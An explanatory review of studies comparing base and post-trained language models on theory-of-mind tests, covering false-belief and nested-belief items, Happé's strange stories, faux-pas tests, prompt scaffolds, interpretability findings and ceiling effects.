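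One explanation is how people choose verbs. If a speaker knows the shop is open, she will normally say "Alex knows the shop is open". If she says "Alex thinks the shop is open", her listener may infer that it is closed, or at least that she isn't sure. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is false, so a language model could learn to associate the word with false beliefs from text alone.

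Children make a related mistake on true-belief controls. Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022), in *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems*, describe a U-shaped curve in which children pass these controls before age four, start to fail them when they begin to pass false-belief tests, and pass again from around age ten. According to Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*, the question itself may confuse them. People don't normally discuss what someone believes unless that person could be wrong, so a child may suspect a trick.

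Schidelko and Rakoczy tested this with 165 children aged four to seven in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (2025). In the standard control, a cat watches someone move a flower to a second box, then leaves and comes back. Among the children who had passed a false-belief test, only 20% of answers about where the cat would look first were correct. The researchers then added a cow that had missed the move, and asked about both animals. The cow's false belief gave them a reason to ask about the cat, and the children answered both questions correctly more often than chance.

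The main rival explanation, from Fabricius, is that young children follow a simple rule: a character who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. The returning cat can't see into the boxes, so children following this rule would still answer wrongly about the cat when the cow is there. They mostly answered correctly, which favours the account based on the oddness of the question. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to a 2026 paper by Fabricius, continues the dispute.

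The children scored 20%, close to OLMo 2 13B's 18.8% on controls with an explicit cue. In both tests, the character watches the move, leaves and returns. But the children failed when asked where the cat would *look*, whereas OLMo 2 13B did well when the last sentence mentioned only an action.

In another test, Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence of each passage to be about the character who had moved the object, as in "Marta thinks the wine is in the". That character knows where the object is, so the second location is always correct. OLMo 2 13B still favored the first location when the sentence contained "thinks".

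If the model's errors came from looking for a sensible reason behind an odd question, it should have done better when David had missed the move, because one character would then be wrong, as in the story with the cow, and there would be a reason to mention Marta's correct belief. Instead, David's false belief pushed the model's answers about Marta further towards the wrong place. The children stopped making the error once the question made sense, but the model's error seems to have come from both an association with the word "thinks" and David's false belief.

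### Does training for cooperation explain the gains?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used their results to test the 2023 hypothesis that post-training helps because it rewards cooperative communication. If post-training makes models better at taking another perspective, they should improve on questions about both true and false beliefs, whatever the wording, and chat models should benefit most.

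The chat models' positive coefficient and weaker dependence on wording fit this prediction, as does the better tracking of OLMo 2 13B. Two results do not fit it: the 32B model's decline on true beliefs, and the 13B model's persistent failure when a character "thinks" something true, which a general gain in perspective-taking should make easy. The team call the answer nuanced and argue that only robust performance across all the conditions would indicate real theory of mind.

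When Trott and colleagues put the same stories to chat models as questions from a user, accuracy rose by less than three points. This weakens a reasonable defense of the hypothesis, which is that the skill might not show in a plain completion because there is no user to cooperate with.

Comparing the stages of training doesn't clearly support the cooperation hypothesis either. If cooperation explains the gains, preference training should matter most. But the smaller OLMo 2 models also gained from supervised fine-tuning, which does not reward a model for suiting a listener. Practice at reading a text closely and answering from it would explain those gains equally well.

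## Why is the gap so much larger for beliefs about beliefs?

When base and chat models complete the same first-order stories, their average scores differ by only a few points. For beliefs about beliefs, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that base Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of items correctly and its chat version 94%. But the two scores come from different prompts, and the base model gets almost every item right when the prompt names the steps to take.

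Steele and colleagues call their second-order results preliminary and hold them to a lower standard of evidence than their main findings. They report these results in the appendices of a July 2026 preprint, partly because some come from a single model.

### Ben, Anna and the cup

In the main test item, Ben thinks a cup is blue, and Anna knows it is red. The model has to finish the sentence "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The correct answer is blue. A model that uses only the cup's real color will answer red.

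Two design choices guard against shortcuts. Both colours appear in every item, so a model can't pass by repeating the only colour it has read. The two statements also come in random order, so repeating the last colour mentioned works only half the time. Steele and colleagues compare accuracy between the two orders and treat a large difference as a sign that the model relies on position. To test the guard against copying, they gave a model with 3 billion weights a version with only one colour, and it scored 94%, compared with 28% when both colours appeared.

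These precautions don't rule out another shortcut. The words "Ben thinks the cup is" appear both in the story and at the end of the unfinished sentence, so a model that copies what followed them the first time will answer "blue". Base models are usually good at this kind of copying, so it is odd that they fail here.

The item is also easier than the ice-cream van story, in which Sally is wrong about what Anne believes. Here, Anna is supposed to be right about what Ben believes, so a model can get every item right by ignoring the words "Anna thinks" and reporting Ben's belief.

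Steele and colleagues also used a second kind of item, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the model has to say what the second thinks the first believes. The model must now work out the first character's belief from the events. But the second character is again right about that belief, so the model can still answer correctly by reporting what the first character believes.

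### Scores by size

Every base model tested, up to the largest at 32 billion weights, failed the cup item as a plain completion. They tended to give the cup's true colour. Base Qwen2.5-7B scored 9%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing between the two colours, so it was consistently wrong rather than unsure. This low starting score is one reason the gap is so large.

Small chat models failed too. On a web page about the paper, Steele and colleagues report that chat models with 3 billion weights scored 36% and those with 7 to 8 billion scored 91%. The second figure is the average of Qwen2.5-7B (94%) and Llama 3.1 8B (88%). Larger chat models made no errors. In the 2023 study, by contrast, Falcon-7B's chat version failed every second-order question.

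The two mid-sized chat models scored very differently on the second kind of item. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97%, and the order of the two locations made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B fell to between 57% and 65%, and its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 points depending on which location came first. Its answers depended mostly on position, so its 88% on the cup item is weak evidence that it follows nested beliefs. Steele and colleagues report only chat models' scores on the second item, so the evidence on base models comes from the cup item.

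### Which prompt produced which score?

The paper doesn't give the prompt next to each headline score, but the formats can be worked out from its other remarks. The 9% comes from a plain completion, since base models failed "the plain completion display". The 94% must come from the chat format, because according to another appendix, even the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B is near chance on second-order items in plain completion, but close to perfect in a chat format.

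| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain completion | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 9% | Not reported |
| **Chat model** | Near chance | 94% |

The 85 points in this table are the difference between the base model on the plain completion and the chat model in its own format. If "near chance" means about 50%, switching from the base model to the chat model adds about 41 points on the plain completion, and then switching the chat model to its own format adds another 44. The first step is an effect of post-training, but it only takes the model from consistently wrong to unreliable.

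Neither version can do the task when both are tested with identical completions. The failure of base models with up to 32 billion parameters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the chat version of the 7B model can't reliably complete the same sentence either.

Steele and colleagues argue that the jump from 9% to 94% rules out a fault in the test, because a copying or format problem "would not respond to instruction-tuning". The jump does show that the items are sound enough for a model to find the intended answer. But it doesn't rule out a format problem, because post-training teaches a model to handle the chat format and should be expected to fix such a problem. The chat model drops to near chance outside that format, which confirms that format matters here.

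The argument is also weak when applied to copying, because post-training could change how readily a model repeats an earlier phrase. The second kind of item gives better support for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, since answering it doesn't depend on repeating a sentence about Ben.

The comparison lacks the base model's score when it is asked a question in ordinary text, which would help to explain the gap. If the score stayed at 9%, the format alone would not be enough to bring out the right answer. If it rose to 90%, the change in format would account for most of the apparent gain from post-training, without any help with the reasoning.

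### Examples work at one level and fail at the next

Base models also have trouble with the first-order version of this test. The text says that Anna believes the cup is blue and that in reality it is red. The model then completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's real colour. Without help, base models tend to give the colour mentioned last.

Four worked examples mostly fix this. Steele and colleagues report that base models given these examples score 95% to 100%, including about 95% for Qwen2.5-7B. The examples use different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so the model can't copy its answers from them. A table elsewhere in the paper gives Qwen2.5-7B only 82% on belief, which is still far from failure, and 98% on the facts. The team warn that scores at this size depend on which items they draw.

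The same kind of help does little for second-order belief. With ordinary worked examples, base Qwen2.5-7B scored 11%, barely above its original 9%. The 14B model reached 37%, mostly by responding to the order of the statements. Unfamiliarity with the answer format can't explain these scores, because the model already answers with a colour, but the wrong one.

A scaffold, a prompt that takes the model through the reasoning, does work. The fuller version, which points out that one belief is nested inside another, brought both base models to 100%. A shorter version worked almost as well, though it gives only two steps, Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief, and no rule for choosing the answer.

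| Prompt for the cup item | Base Qwen2.5-7B | Base Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 11% | 37% |
| Two steps, no rule for choosing | 99% | 100% |
| Full reasoning scaffold | 100% | 100% |

Steele and colleagues call this an elicitation gap in the paper and, slightly more cautiously, "largely an elicitation gap" on their web page. They also say comparing the two 7B versions doesn't settle why post-training helps.

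### Does the scaffold reveal an ability or supply part of it?

Steele and colleagues argue that if a prompt can bring a model from near zero to near 100%, the model must already have the necessary representations. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the shorter scaffold doesn't specify which colour to choose. They also found that base models correctly repeated a nested belief 96% of the time when the text stated it outright and the prompt cued it.

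This shows that the base models can carry out the steps. It is less clear whether they can work out a nested belief, because the scaffold splits a second-order question into steps, and the first step has the same answer as the full question. The model is first asked what Ben believes, then what Anna thinks he believes. Both answers are blue, so a model can pass by getting the first one right and repeating it.

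A harder item would separate the two possibilities. Suppose Ben thought the cup was blue, then looked and saw that it was red, but Anna doesn't know he looked. Anna still thinks Ben thinks it is blue. A model that finds Ben's current belief and repeats it will answer red. If base models passed this item with the two-step scaffold, the case for a hidden ability would be much stronger.

Another check would be to try the scaffold on a 3B base model, which should pass if the scaffold more or less gives away the answer and fail if it brings out an ability that only larger models have. On first-order belief, four examples helped Qwen2.5-3B work out a belief from what a character had seen, raising its score to 87% regardless of order. But when the text stated both a belief and a conflicting fact, the examples only taught it to go by the order of the sentences. So a good prompt doesn't make every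 model succeed at every task, but the paper doesn't report how small models do with the second-order scaffold.

The cup item is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether Anna knows what Ben thinks. She knows the cup is red and might reasonably assume that Ben does too, which would make "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is red" a sensible answer. The word "actually" is a slight hint that Anna knows Ben is wrong, but the study has no human scores to show how people would understand it.

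A scaffold that mentions Anna's view of Ben's belief removes much of this ambiguity, because it implies that she has a view about what he really thinks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer question, as it did for the children who stopped failing true-belief controls once there was a reason to ask about the cat. The item about the moved object is less ambiguous, because the second character moves the object while the first is away and so has good grounds to think he is mistaken.

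When comparing models, deciding to take the steps is also part of the skill. A pupil who solves a problem only when a teacher says "first find Ben's belief, then ask what Anna makes of it" can do each step, but hasn't shown that she would think of them herself. In the chat format, Qwen2.5-7B gets 94% without being led through the steps. Post-training seems to have made it routinely answer the nested question as intended, which is a gain for users even if the base model could already do each step.

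### A larger pair on deeper nesting

The only other matched pair of models tested on a sizeable set of nested-belief items is much bigger. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights, with Flan-PaLM, the version Google trained to follow instructions. According to the paper, the two differ only in that later training. Its list of models labels the base model "PaLM 2" but gives the size and reference of the original PaLM.

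The test follows the format of the Imposing Memory test, on which base models had scored lower than children in 2023. It has seven new stories of about 200 words, each with ten true/false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The statements about mental states range from one character's thought to thoughts nested five levels deep. Street and colleagues count the reader's mental state as the first order, so their "order 3" is what most researchers call second-order.

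Both models received the same prompts and the same likelihood scoring. The team added up the probabilities of "True", "true" and "TRUE", did the same for the three spellings of "false", and took the larger total as the answer. Each statement appeared in four forms, which combined two wordings of the instructions with two orders of the words "true" and "false". The 14 statements at each level of nesting therefore gave 56 answers.

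| Statements | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | Difference | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 64% | 100% | 36 points | 96% |
| Second-order | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 93% |
| Third-order | 59% | 79% | 20 points | 82% |
| Fourth-order | 61% | 77% | 16 points | 98% |
| Fifth-order | 57% | 71% | 14 points | 82% |
| All mental states | 59% | 84% | 25 points | 90% |
| Facts | 60% | 94% | 34 points | 98% |

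The adult column counts a statement as correct if most of the people who read it answered correctly, so it overstates how well a typical person did.

The gap between PaLM and Flan-PaLM is hardly larger for second-order beliefs (40 points) than for first-order ones (36 points), a difference of two answers out of 56. At deeper levels the gap shrinks because Flan-PaLM gets worse, while PaLM stays close to chance at every level.

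The factual statements only require remembering what happened in the story, yet PaLM got just 60% of them right, almost exactly its score on mental states. Flan-PaLM scored 34 points higher on the factual statements, a larger gap than the average on mental states, so most of what it gained from instruction tuning can't be specific to reasoning about minds. The paper's discussion describes PaLM as having done well on the factual statements, which the paper's results contradict.

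PaLM's answers also depended on the order of the options. It answered "true" 73% of the time when the options were "true or false", and 47% of the time when they were "false or true". Flan-PaLM's figures were 59% and 58%. Such a large shift suggests that PaLM was struggling with the form of the test, so its low scores are weak evidence about its grasp of other people's beliefs.

Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind appears between 175 and 540 billion parameters and that fine-tuning is needed to realise it. The results fit the claim about fine-tuning, but that claim applies to answering true/false statements in general. The claim about size looks doubtful now that a chat model with 7 billion parameters can pass simpler second-order items, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

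### Does post-training add machinery or reuse it?

Another way to tell a new ability from an old one is to look inside the models. Steele and colleagues run a model on one item whose answer is blue and another whose answer is red, then copy a small part of the model's internal state from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from blue to red, that part, which they call a value slot, must carry the colour. A separate part at the end of the question, which they call a router, determines whether the answer reflects a character's belief or the facts.

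The value slot in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B matches the one in the base model as closely as the method can measure. The two differ no more than the slots found by searching a single model twice from different random starts. This suggests that post-training kept the existing storage for attributed values.

That is a limited kind of reuse, though, because the slot isn't specific to beliefs. It also stores the true colour, and a slot found with questions about beliefs controls answers about the facts almost as well. The router is more relevant because it separates belief from fact. Steele and colleagues found working routers in both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and copying one switched the answer between belief and fact every time. They don't report how closely the two versions' routers match.

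One result suggests that post-training may add to how models infer beliefs. A text can state a character's belief or leave the reader to infer it from what the character saw. In the base models, a slot found with stated beliefs also controls inferred beliefs, with at least 74% of its full effect. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B this falls to 47%, while a slot found with inferred beliefs still controls stated beliefs with 89% of its full effect. Steele and colleagues think post-training enlarged the part of the process that infers a belief from what a character could see. The chat version of OLMo 2 7B shows no such imbalance, so this may be specific to Qwen.

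They found that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B uses the same slot for nested beliefs as for first-order beliefs. This is almost bound to happen on items like the cup, because the answer is Ben's belief in both cases. However, base Qwen2.5-14B used a separate router for the nested belief in a story about deception with three colours, where the nested belief differs from the first-order one. This evidence comes from one model, but it is a base model, so pretraining alone can produce a mechanism for selecting a belief about a belief.

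The mechanism may not be specific to minds. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked at other contexts in which an object can have a second colour, such as a painting, a dream or the previous day. A router found with one kind of context could also control the others, at 71% to 89% of full strength on average across three model families. One of the models was Pythia-2.8b, which has had no post-training. The Pythia models tested on the 192 false-belief passages all scored at chance, so having such a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a model can use it to follow a story.

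*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed before-and-after comparison. It tests whether models can keep track of where things are, which false-belief stories also require. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The team compared Llama-7B with three versions of it that had been trained further. In the base model, they identified 72 attention heads (components that move information between words) that could do the task on their own as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in the other versions.

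| Model | Further training | Accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism that the base model already has. They took the output of the heads that fetch the object's name in an arithmetic-trained model and copied it into Llama-7B, which then did as well as the trained model. The mechanism also grew from 72 heads in the base model to 175 in the two arithmetic-trained models, including roughly all of the original 72.

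Of the three models, only Vicuna was trained on conversations, and it gained just one point. The model trained on arithmetic gained more, which lends some support to the idea that practice at careful, structured problems can help a model follow a story, without any reward for taking another person's perspective. But the task has no characters or beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues warn that one task and three trained models can't show how general the pattern is.

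Older work also suggests that pretraining matters more than later training for how models represent a described situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used simple classifiers to read the state of objects, such as the contents of a beaker, from models' internal activations. Both pretraining and later training on the task's own texts improved the results, but leaving out pretraining worsened them more. That later training was much narrower than the post-training of a chat model.

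*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a finding by Bortoletto and colleagues that models' representations of beliefs become more reliable with instruction tuning. This is the best available sign that post-training improves the belief representations themselves. Steele and colleagues add that, in the same study, information about the true state of the world appears in the earliest layers and the character's belief appears in later layers, and that editing the activations can correct the model's mistakes. Irrelevant changes to the prompt also altered the representations, so part of the improvement after tuning could be another elicitation gap, this time inside the model.

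Other detailed studies of how models represent beliefs can't help with the comparison because they started with post-trained models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* used Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Both models have public base versions, so other researchers could repeat the measurements on those versions.

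## What is known from strange stories and faux-pas tests?

Outside false belief, researchers have hardly ever tested a base model alongside its own chat version. The clearest such pair tested on the strange stories is Falcon-7B and its chat version, but the Leiden team gave the two models different prompts in 2023. On faux pas, the closest comparison involves two pairs of commercial models with matching names. The lack of direct comparisons is unfortunate because both tests are about what people say to each other. If post-training helps by rewarding cooperative communication, the gain should be easy to see in these tests.

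### Two GPT-3 models on Happé's stories

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, gave GPT-3 models and adults EPITOME, a set of six theory-of-mind tests, one of which consists of Happé's 24 strange stories. They wanted to know how far exposure to language alone can produce human-like answers, so they tested four base models of increasing size (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

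Each strange story was followed by two questions, first whether a character's remark was true and then why the character made it. The prompt gave the models the correct answer to the first question, "No", and they had to answer the second. Before the story, they received the same instructions and example as the human participants. The example was a story without mental states, followed by answers to both questions. Two research assistants marked the explanations by Happé's rubric, with a third to break ties. They marked the models' answers together with the human ones and did not know that a language model had written any of them.

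The human participants were 44 undergraduates. Jones and colleagues dropped 16 of them for scoring below 66% on control stories without mental states, and removed the 7% of trials in which a participant had answered the first question wrongly.

The base models scored 19%, 31%, 48% and 75% in order of size. Text-davinci-002 scored 83%, not significantly below the adults' 86%.

The tuned model leads davinci by eight points, or two stories' worth of marks out of 24. Jones and colleagues did not test this difference, and it can't be credited to post-training because the two models have different lineages. Scores rose much more with size, by 56 points from ada to davinci.

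In the Leiden study, the base model davinci scored below the children on most strange stories. In this study, markers who did not know its answers came from a machine accepted its explanations for three quarters of the stories. The two studies differ in their stories, marking and human participants, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference in results. But the example and the supplied first answer probably helped, and an unsuitable prompt may have hidden some of what davinci could do in 2023.

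Three other EPITOME tests also go beyond simple false belief:

| Test | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange stories | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Nested mental states, up to seven levels | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| Indirect requests | 47% | 50% | 63% |
| Meaning of "some", first version | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| Meaning of "some", second version | 49% | 45% | 73% |

In the test of indirect requests, someone remarks that it is cold, and the reader has to judge whether this is a request to turn on the heater. It probably isn't if the speaker knows the heater is broken. Text-davinci-002 treated every remark as a request and so scored exactly 50%.

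In the last test, a speaker says that "some" of three pizzas have cheese in the crust. This suggests that not all do, but only if the speaker has looked at all three. On the first version, the tuned model scored half as high as the base model. Adults also did poorly, and Jones and colleagues suspect that the wording was ambiguous. They also devised the scoring themselves and warn that it may not measure reasoning about minds reliably. Even so, the tuned model did not do better on every test, and it did worst on a test of conversational meaning, where training for cooperation should have helped.

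### Multiple-choice stories

Marking written explanations by hand is slow and expensive. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *ToMBench*, a large multiple-choice test that includes 407 questions on strange stories and 560 on faux pas. They took ideas from social media posts, wrote the stories in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translations by hand. Questions such as "Is what she said true?" have two options, and questions about a speaker's reasons have four.

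Twenty graduate students, working in Chinese, scored 89.2% on the strange stories and 80.4% on the faux-pas test. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 83.0% and 76.6% on the same tests in Chinese, and 81.1% and 71.8% in English. LLaMA2-13B-Chat scored only 58% on both tests in English. Chen and colleagues think the faux-pas test looked relatively easy partly because many of its questions had only two options.

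As with Kosinski's tasks, the scoring rule changed the size of the gap. When a story counted only if the test-taker answered every question about it correctly, the models' average scores across the benchmark fell by at least 20 points and the students' by 13.6. The students' lead over the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step almost never raised their scores.

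Nine of the ten models in *ToMBench* are clearly chat models. The tenth is listed only as Mistral-7B-v0.2, and no other version of it was tested. Chen and colleagues' test items are suitable for base models, but their study therefore does not compare a base model with its chat version. The 2026 studies of open-weight pairs by Trott, Kouwenhoven and their colleagues used only false-belief stories. None of the studies described here gives strange stories or faux-pas items to both the base and chat versions of a LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma or OLMo model, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere.

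### The nearest thing to a matched pair on faux pas

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on several datasets, including 44 faux-pas stories with four questions each. The models included AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Grande and Jumbo, each with and without instruction training. The names suggest that the two versions of each model share pretrained weights, but the paper does not establish this.

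| Model | Faux-pas questions: base | Faux-pas questions: instruct | Two-option social stories: base | Two-option social stories: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grande | 45% | 58% | 75% | 6% |
| Jumbo | 38% | 45% | 68% | 48% |
| Always the most common answer | 55% | 55% | 52% | 52% |

On the faux-pas test, the instruct versions scored 13 and 7 points higher than the base versions. But three of the four scores are below the 55% that would come from always giving the most common answer, and the fourth is barely above it. No model answered all the questions correctly for even one story. With scores this low, the gains could come from giving more answers of the right kind, such as "Yes" or "No", without understanding the stories any better.

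The other columns support this suspicion. These items describe simple shapes as characters, such as a circle surprised by a triangle bursting in, and ask which of two feelings or reactions fits. Guessing would get about half of them right. Grande's instruct version scored 6%, so it can hardly have been choosing between the two options. Its replies probably did not match the expected form. If format can cause a 69-point drop on one dataset, it could easily account for a 13-point gain on another.

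An earlier study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023), offers another imperfect comparison. It gave 14 models the original children's test, which has ten faux-pas stories and ten controls. The models included T5-11b and a model of similar size from the same family, Flan-T5-xxl, which Google had trained on instructions. T5-11b answered all four questions correctly for one faux-pas story, and Flan-T5-xxl did so for four stories. Children aged nine to eleven average 8.2 out of ten.

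Flan-T5-xxl distinguished faux-pas stories from controls better than T5-11b did. When asked whether anyone had said something they should not have said, T5-11b was right on eight of the ten faux-pas stories and none of the ten controls, so it hardly distinguished between them. Flan-T5-xxl was right on five faux-pas stories and eight controls. The two shares added together, minus 1, as for false and true beliefs, come to −0.2 for T5-11b and 0.3 for Flan-T5-xxl. When the question was whether the speaker knew the awkward fact, the values are 0.3 for T5-11b and 0.5 for Flan-T5-xxl.

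This looks like a real improvement in telling the stories apart, but one different answer changes either value by 0.1. The prompts also differed, since T5-11b had to fill a blank after "Answer:", while Flan-T5-xxl received only the story and the question. The researchers also used different methods to choose the output words.

The second question asks for the offending remark, so the right response in a control story is to reject the question. Every model in the published results except ChatGPT scored zero on it, usually by picking a harmless remark or inventing one. ChatGPT got all ten right and passed nine control stories overall. Shapira and colleagues later found that its advantage came partly from the website, where the model could read earlier messages, which helped it stay consistent.

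### Why did GPT-4 do badly on faux pas?

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* does not compare base and chat models either, because GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and all three sizes of LLaMA 2 were chat versions. It is useful because its follow-up tests showed why a model had failed.

In one faux-pas story, Jill has put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The correct answer to the question "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" is no. GPT-4 scored well below the human participants on such questions, and GPT-3.5 got almost none right. LLaMA2-70B did better than people, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions. On strange stories, GPT-4 did better than people, GPT-3.5 did about as well, and LLaMA2-70B did worse.

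The GPT models recognised that the listener would be hurt. Their mistakes nearly all took the same form, which was to reply that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker had known. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not work out what the speaker knew.
- They could think of the right explanation but did not find it more likely than the others.
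- They found it the most likely but were too cautious to commit to it.

To decide between these explanations, the team asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, instead of asking whether she knew. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal, although it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and missed the faux pas on about 9%. This supports the third explanation, because a model that could not work out or rank the possibilities should have failed the new question too.

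A model could still pass by always answering that the speaker didn't know, because that was always the correct answer. To prevent this, the team wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the awkward fact, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in a neutral version it suggested neither.

GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. It expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version, compared with 6 for the faux pas. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge, and its answers to every version reported an offensive remark. Its perfect score on the original test may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "didn't know" and report offence regardless of the story.

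### How much of the problem is caution?

Other results suggest that caution explains a lot, though perhaps not everything. In the 2023 study by Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, all 20 of ChatGPT's open answers to the first question were noncommittal, though 18 contained the correct answer. None of the answers from text-davinci-003, Flan-T5-xxl or T5-11b were noncommittal. Text-davinci-003 had also gone through post-training, so post-training does not seem to produce caution in general. The caution may depend on what the developers rewarded.

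In the same study, the researchers then tried to remove this caution by telling the models to answer only "Yes" or "No" and, if in doubt, to give the most probable answer. ChatGPT still recognised only six of the ten faux pas and judged the speaker's knowledge correctly in seven. Reluctance to commit can't explain these errors, because the model had to choose an answer, but the test used an early version of ChatGPT and a small set of stories.

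Scores also depend on how the test is marked. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on a faux-pas test in both English and German, close to the 95% scored by neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German, although it had scored near zero in Strachan and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the 2026 study awarded up to six points for each story, while Strachan and colleagues scored only the question about what the speaker knew. A noncommittal answer to that question would lose all the credit for a story in Strachan and colleagues' study, but only some of the points in the 2026 study. The model versions and prompts may also have differed.

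Giving no credit for "the story doesn't say" is also debatable. The story about the curtains doesn't state what Lisa knew. People infer that she didn't know because a friend would be unlikely to insult a new purchase on purpose, and the test gives credit for that assumption. Strachan and colleagues accept that GPT-4 can make this inference, but think the model really differs from people because it doesn't commit to the inference unprompted. Shapira and colleagues (2024) are stricter, arguing that a model with a robust theory of mind should succeed however the researcher asks the question.

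### Can post-training lower a faux-pas score?

Strachan and colleagues attribute the caution to measures, including further training, that OpenAI took to stop its models from inventing facts. If they are right, post-training could lower a faux-pas score without changing the underlying inference.

Suppose a base model answers "No" to the question about Lisa 60% of the time and "Yes" 20%, while its chat version answers "No" 15% of the time and "Yes" 5%, and mostly says the answer is unclear the rest of the time. Both answer "No" three times as often as "Yes", but a marker would score the base model at 60% and the chat model at 15%.

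The reworded question can't establish that this happened to GPT-4. It shows that GPT-4 rates ignorance as the more likely explanation, but not why it didn't commit to that answer under the first wording. A base model might also not commit, because its training text includes careful readers pointing out what a story leaves open. Finding out would require putting both wordings to GPT-4 and to its base model. If the base model committed to an answer under both wordings and GPT-4 did so only under the second, post-training would be the likely cause. If neither model committed under the first wording, the caution would have come from pretraining or from the story itself.

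OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model. Meta did release base versions of LLaMA 2, but the chat version of LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem from GPT-4 and never expressed uncertainty in the test with three versions of each story, even when the story gave no indication of what the speaker knew. Comparing it with its base model could show whether post-training led it to assume that the speaker didn't know, but would not explain GPT-4's caution.

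### When nearly every answer is right

A newer problem with strange stories is that good models now make too few mistakes. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues published a rerun of the Leiden tests on GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, which they tested with and without written reasoning. They included no base models. All five set-ups scored perfectly on lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. GPT-5 also scored perfectly on sarcasm and double bluff, the only categories where any set-up lost points.

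This is a ceiling effect, where a test can't separate models that are already at or near its maximum score. Suppose one model explains 99% of all possible strange stories correctly and another explains 95%, so the second makes five times as many mistakes. On a test of 21 stories, if errors are independent, the first has an 81% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 34% chance. About 28% of the time, both would score 100% and the test would show no difference between them.

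The two set-ups of Claude are a real example. The table gives averages of the published scores for the strange stories and the altered tasks. The altered tasks are false-belief stories with a change that should affect the answer, such as having the character write the misleading label himself.

| Test | Claude with reasoning | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first- and second-order | 100% | 100% |
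| Strange stories | 95% | 95% |
| Imposing Memory | 100% | 92% |
| Altered false-belief tasks | 71% | 50% |

The effect of reasoning appears in the altered tasks, where the gap is 21 points. These tasks leave much more room for error than those in the first two rows, where reasoning seems to make no difference.

De Haan and colleagues think reasoning models do better because they find the right solution more reliably, not because they reason about minds in a new way. They cite earlier research suggesting that reasoning training mostly helps a model find answers its base model could already produce. That would fit the evidence on elicitation from nested beliefs, but their own tests can't confirm it because they didn't include the base models.

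A ceiling would distort a comparison of base and chat models in the same way. If a base model scores 75%, as davinci did, post-training can add at most 25 points. If a stronger base model scores 95% with a suitable prompt, post-training can add at most 5 points, however much it improves the model. A shrinking gap between newer base and chat models on these stories would therefore be weak evidence that post-training had stopped helping.

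The few remaining mistakes are also hard to interpret. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen drops a pack of flour, which spills everywhere. His father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini raised sarcasm as a possibility but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess. In another story, a clever child playing hide-and-seek picks the obvious hiding place, and some models attributed the choice to better cover rather than a double bluff. De Haan and colleagues concede that these answers make some sense. When so few points separate the models, their ranking can depend on whether a marker accepts a reasonable alternative reading.

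Harder stories could make the test useful again for strong models. The benchmark *CogToM* (2026) includes items based on Happé's stories and the faux-pas test, makes some situations more complex, and adds new ones about flattery and jealousy.
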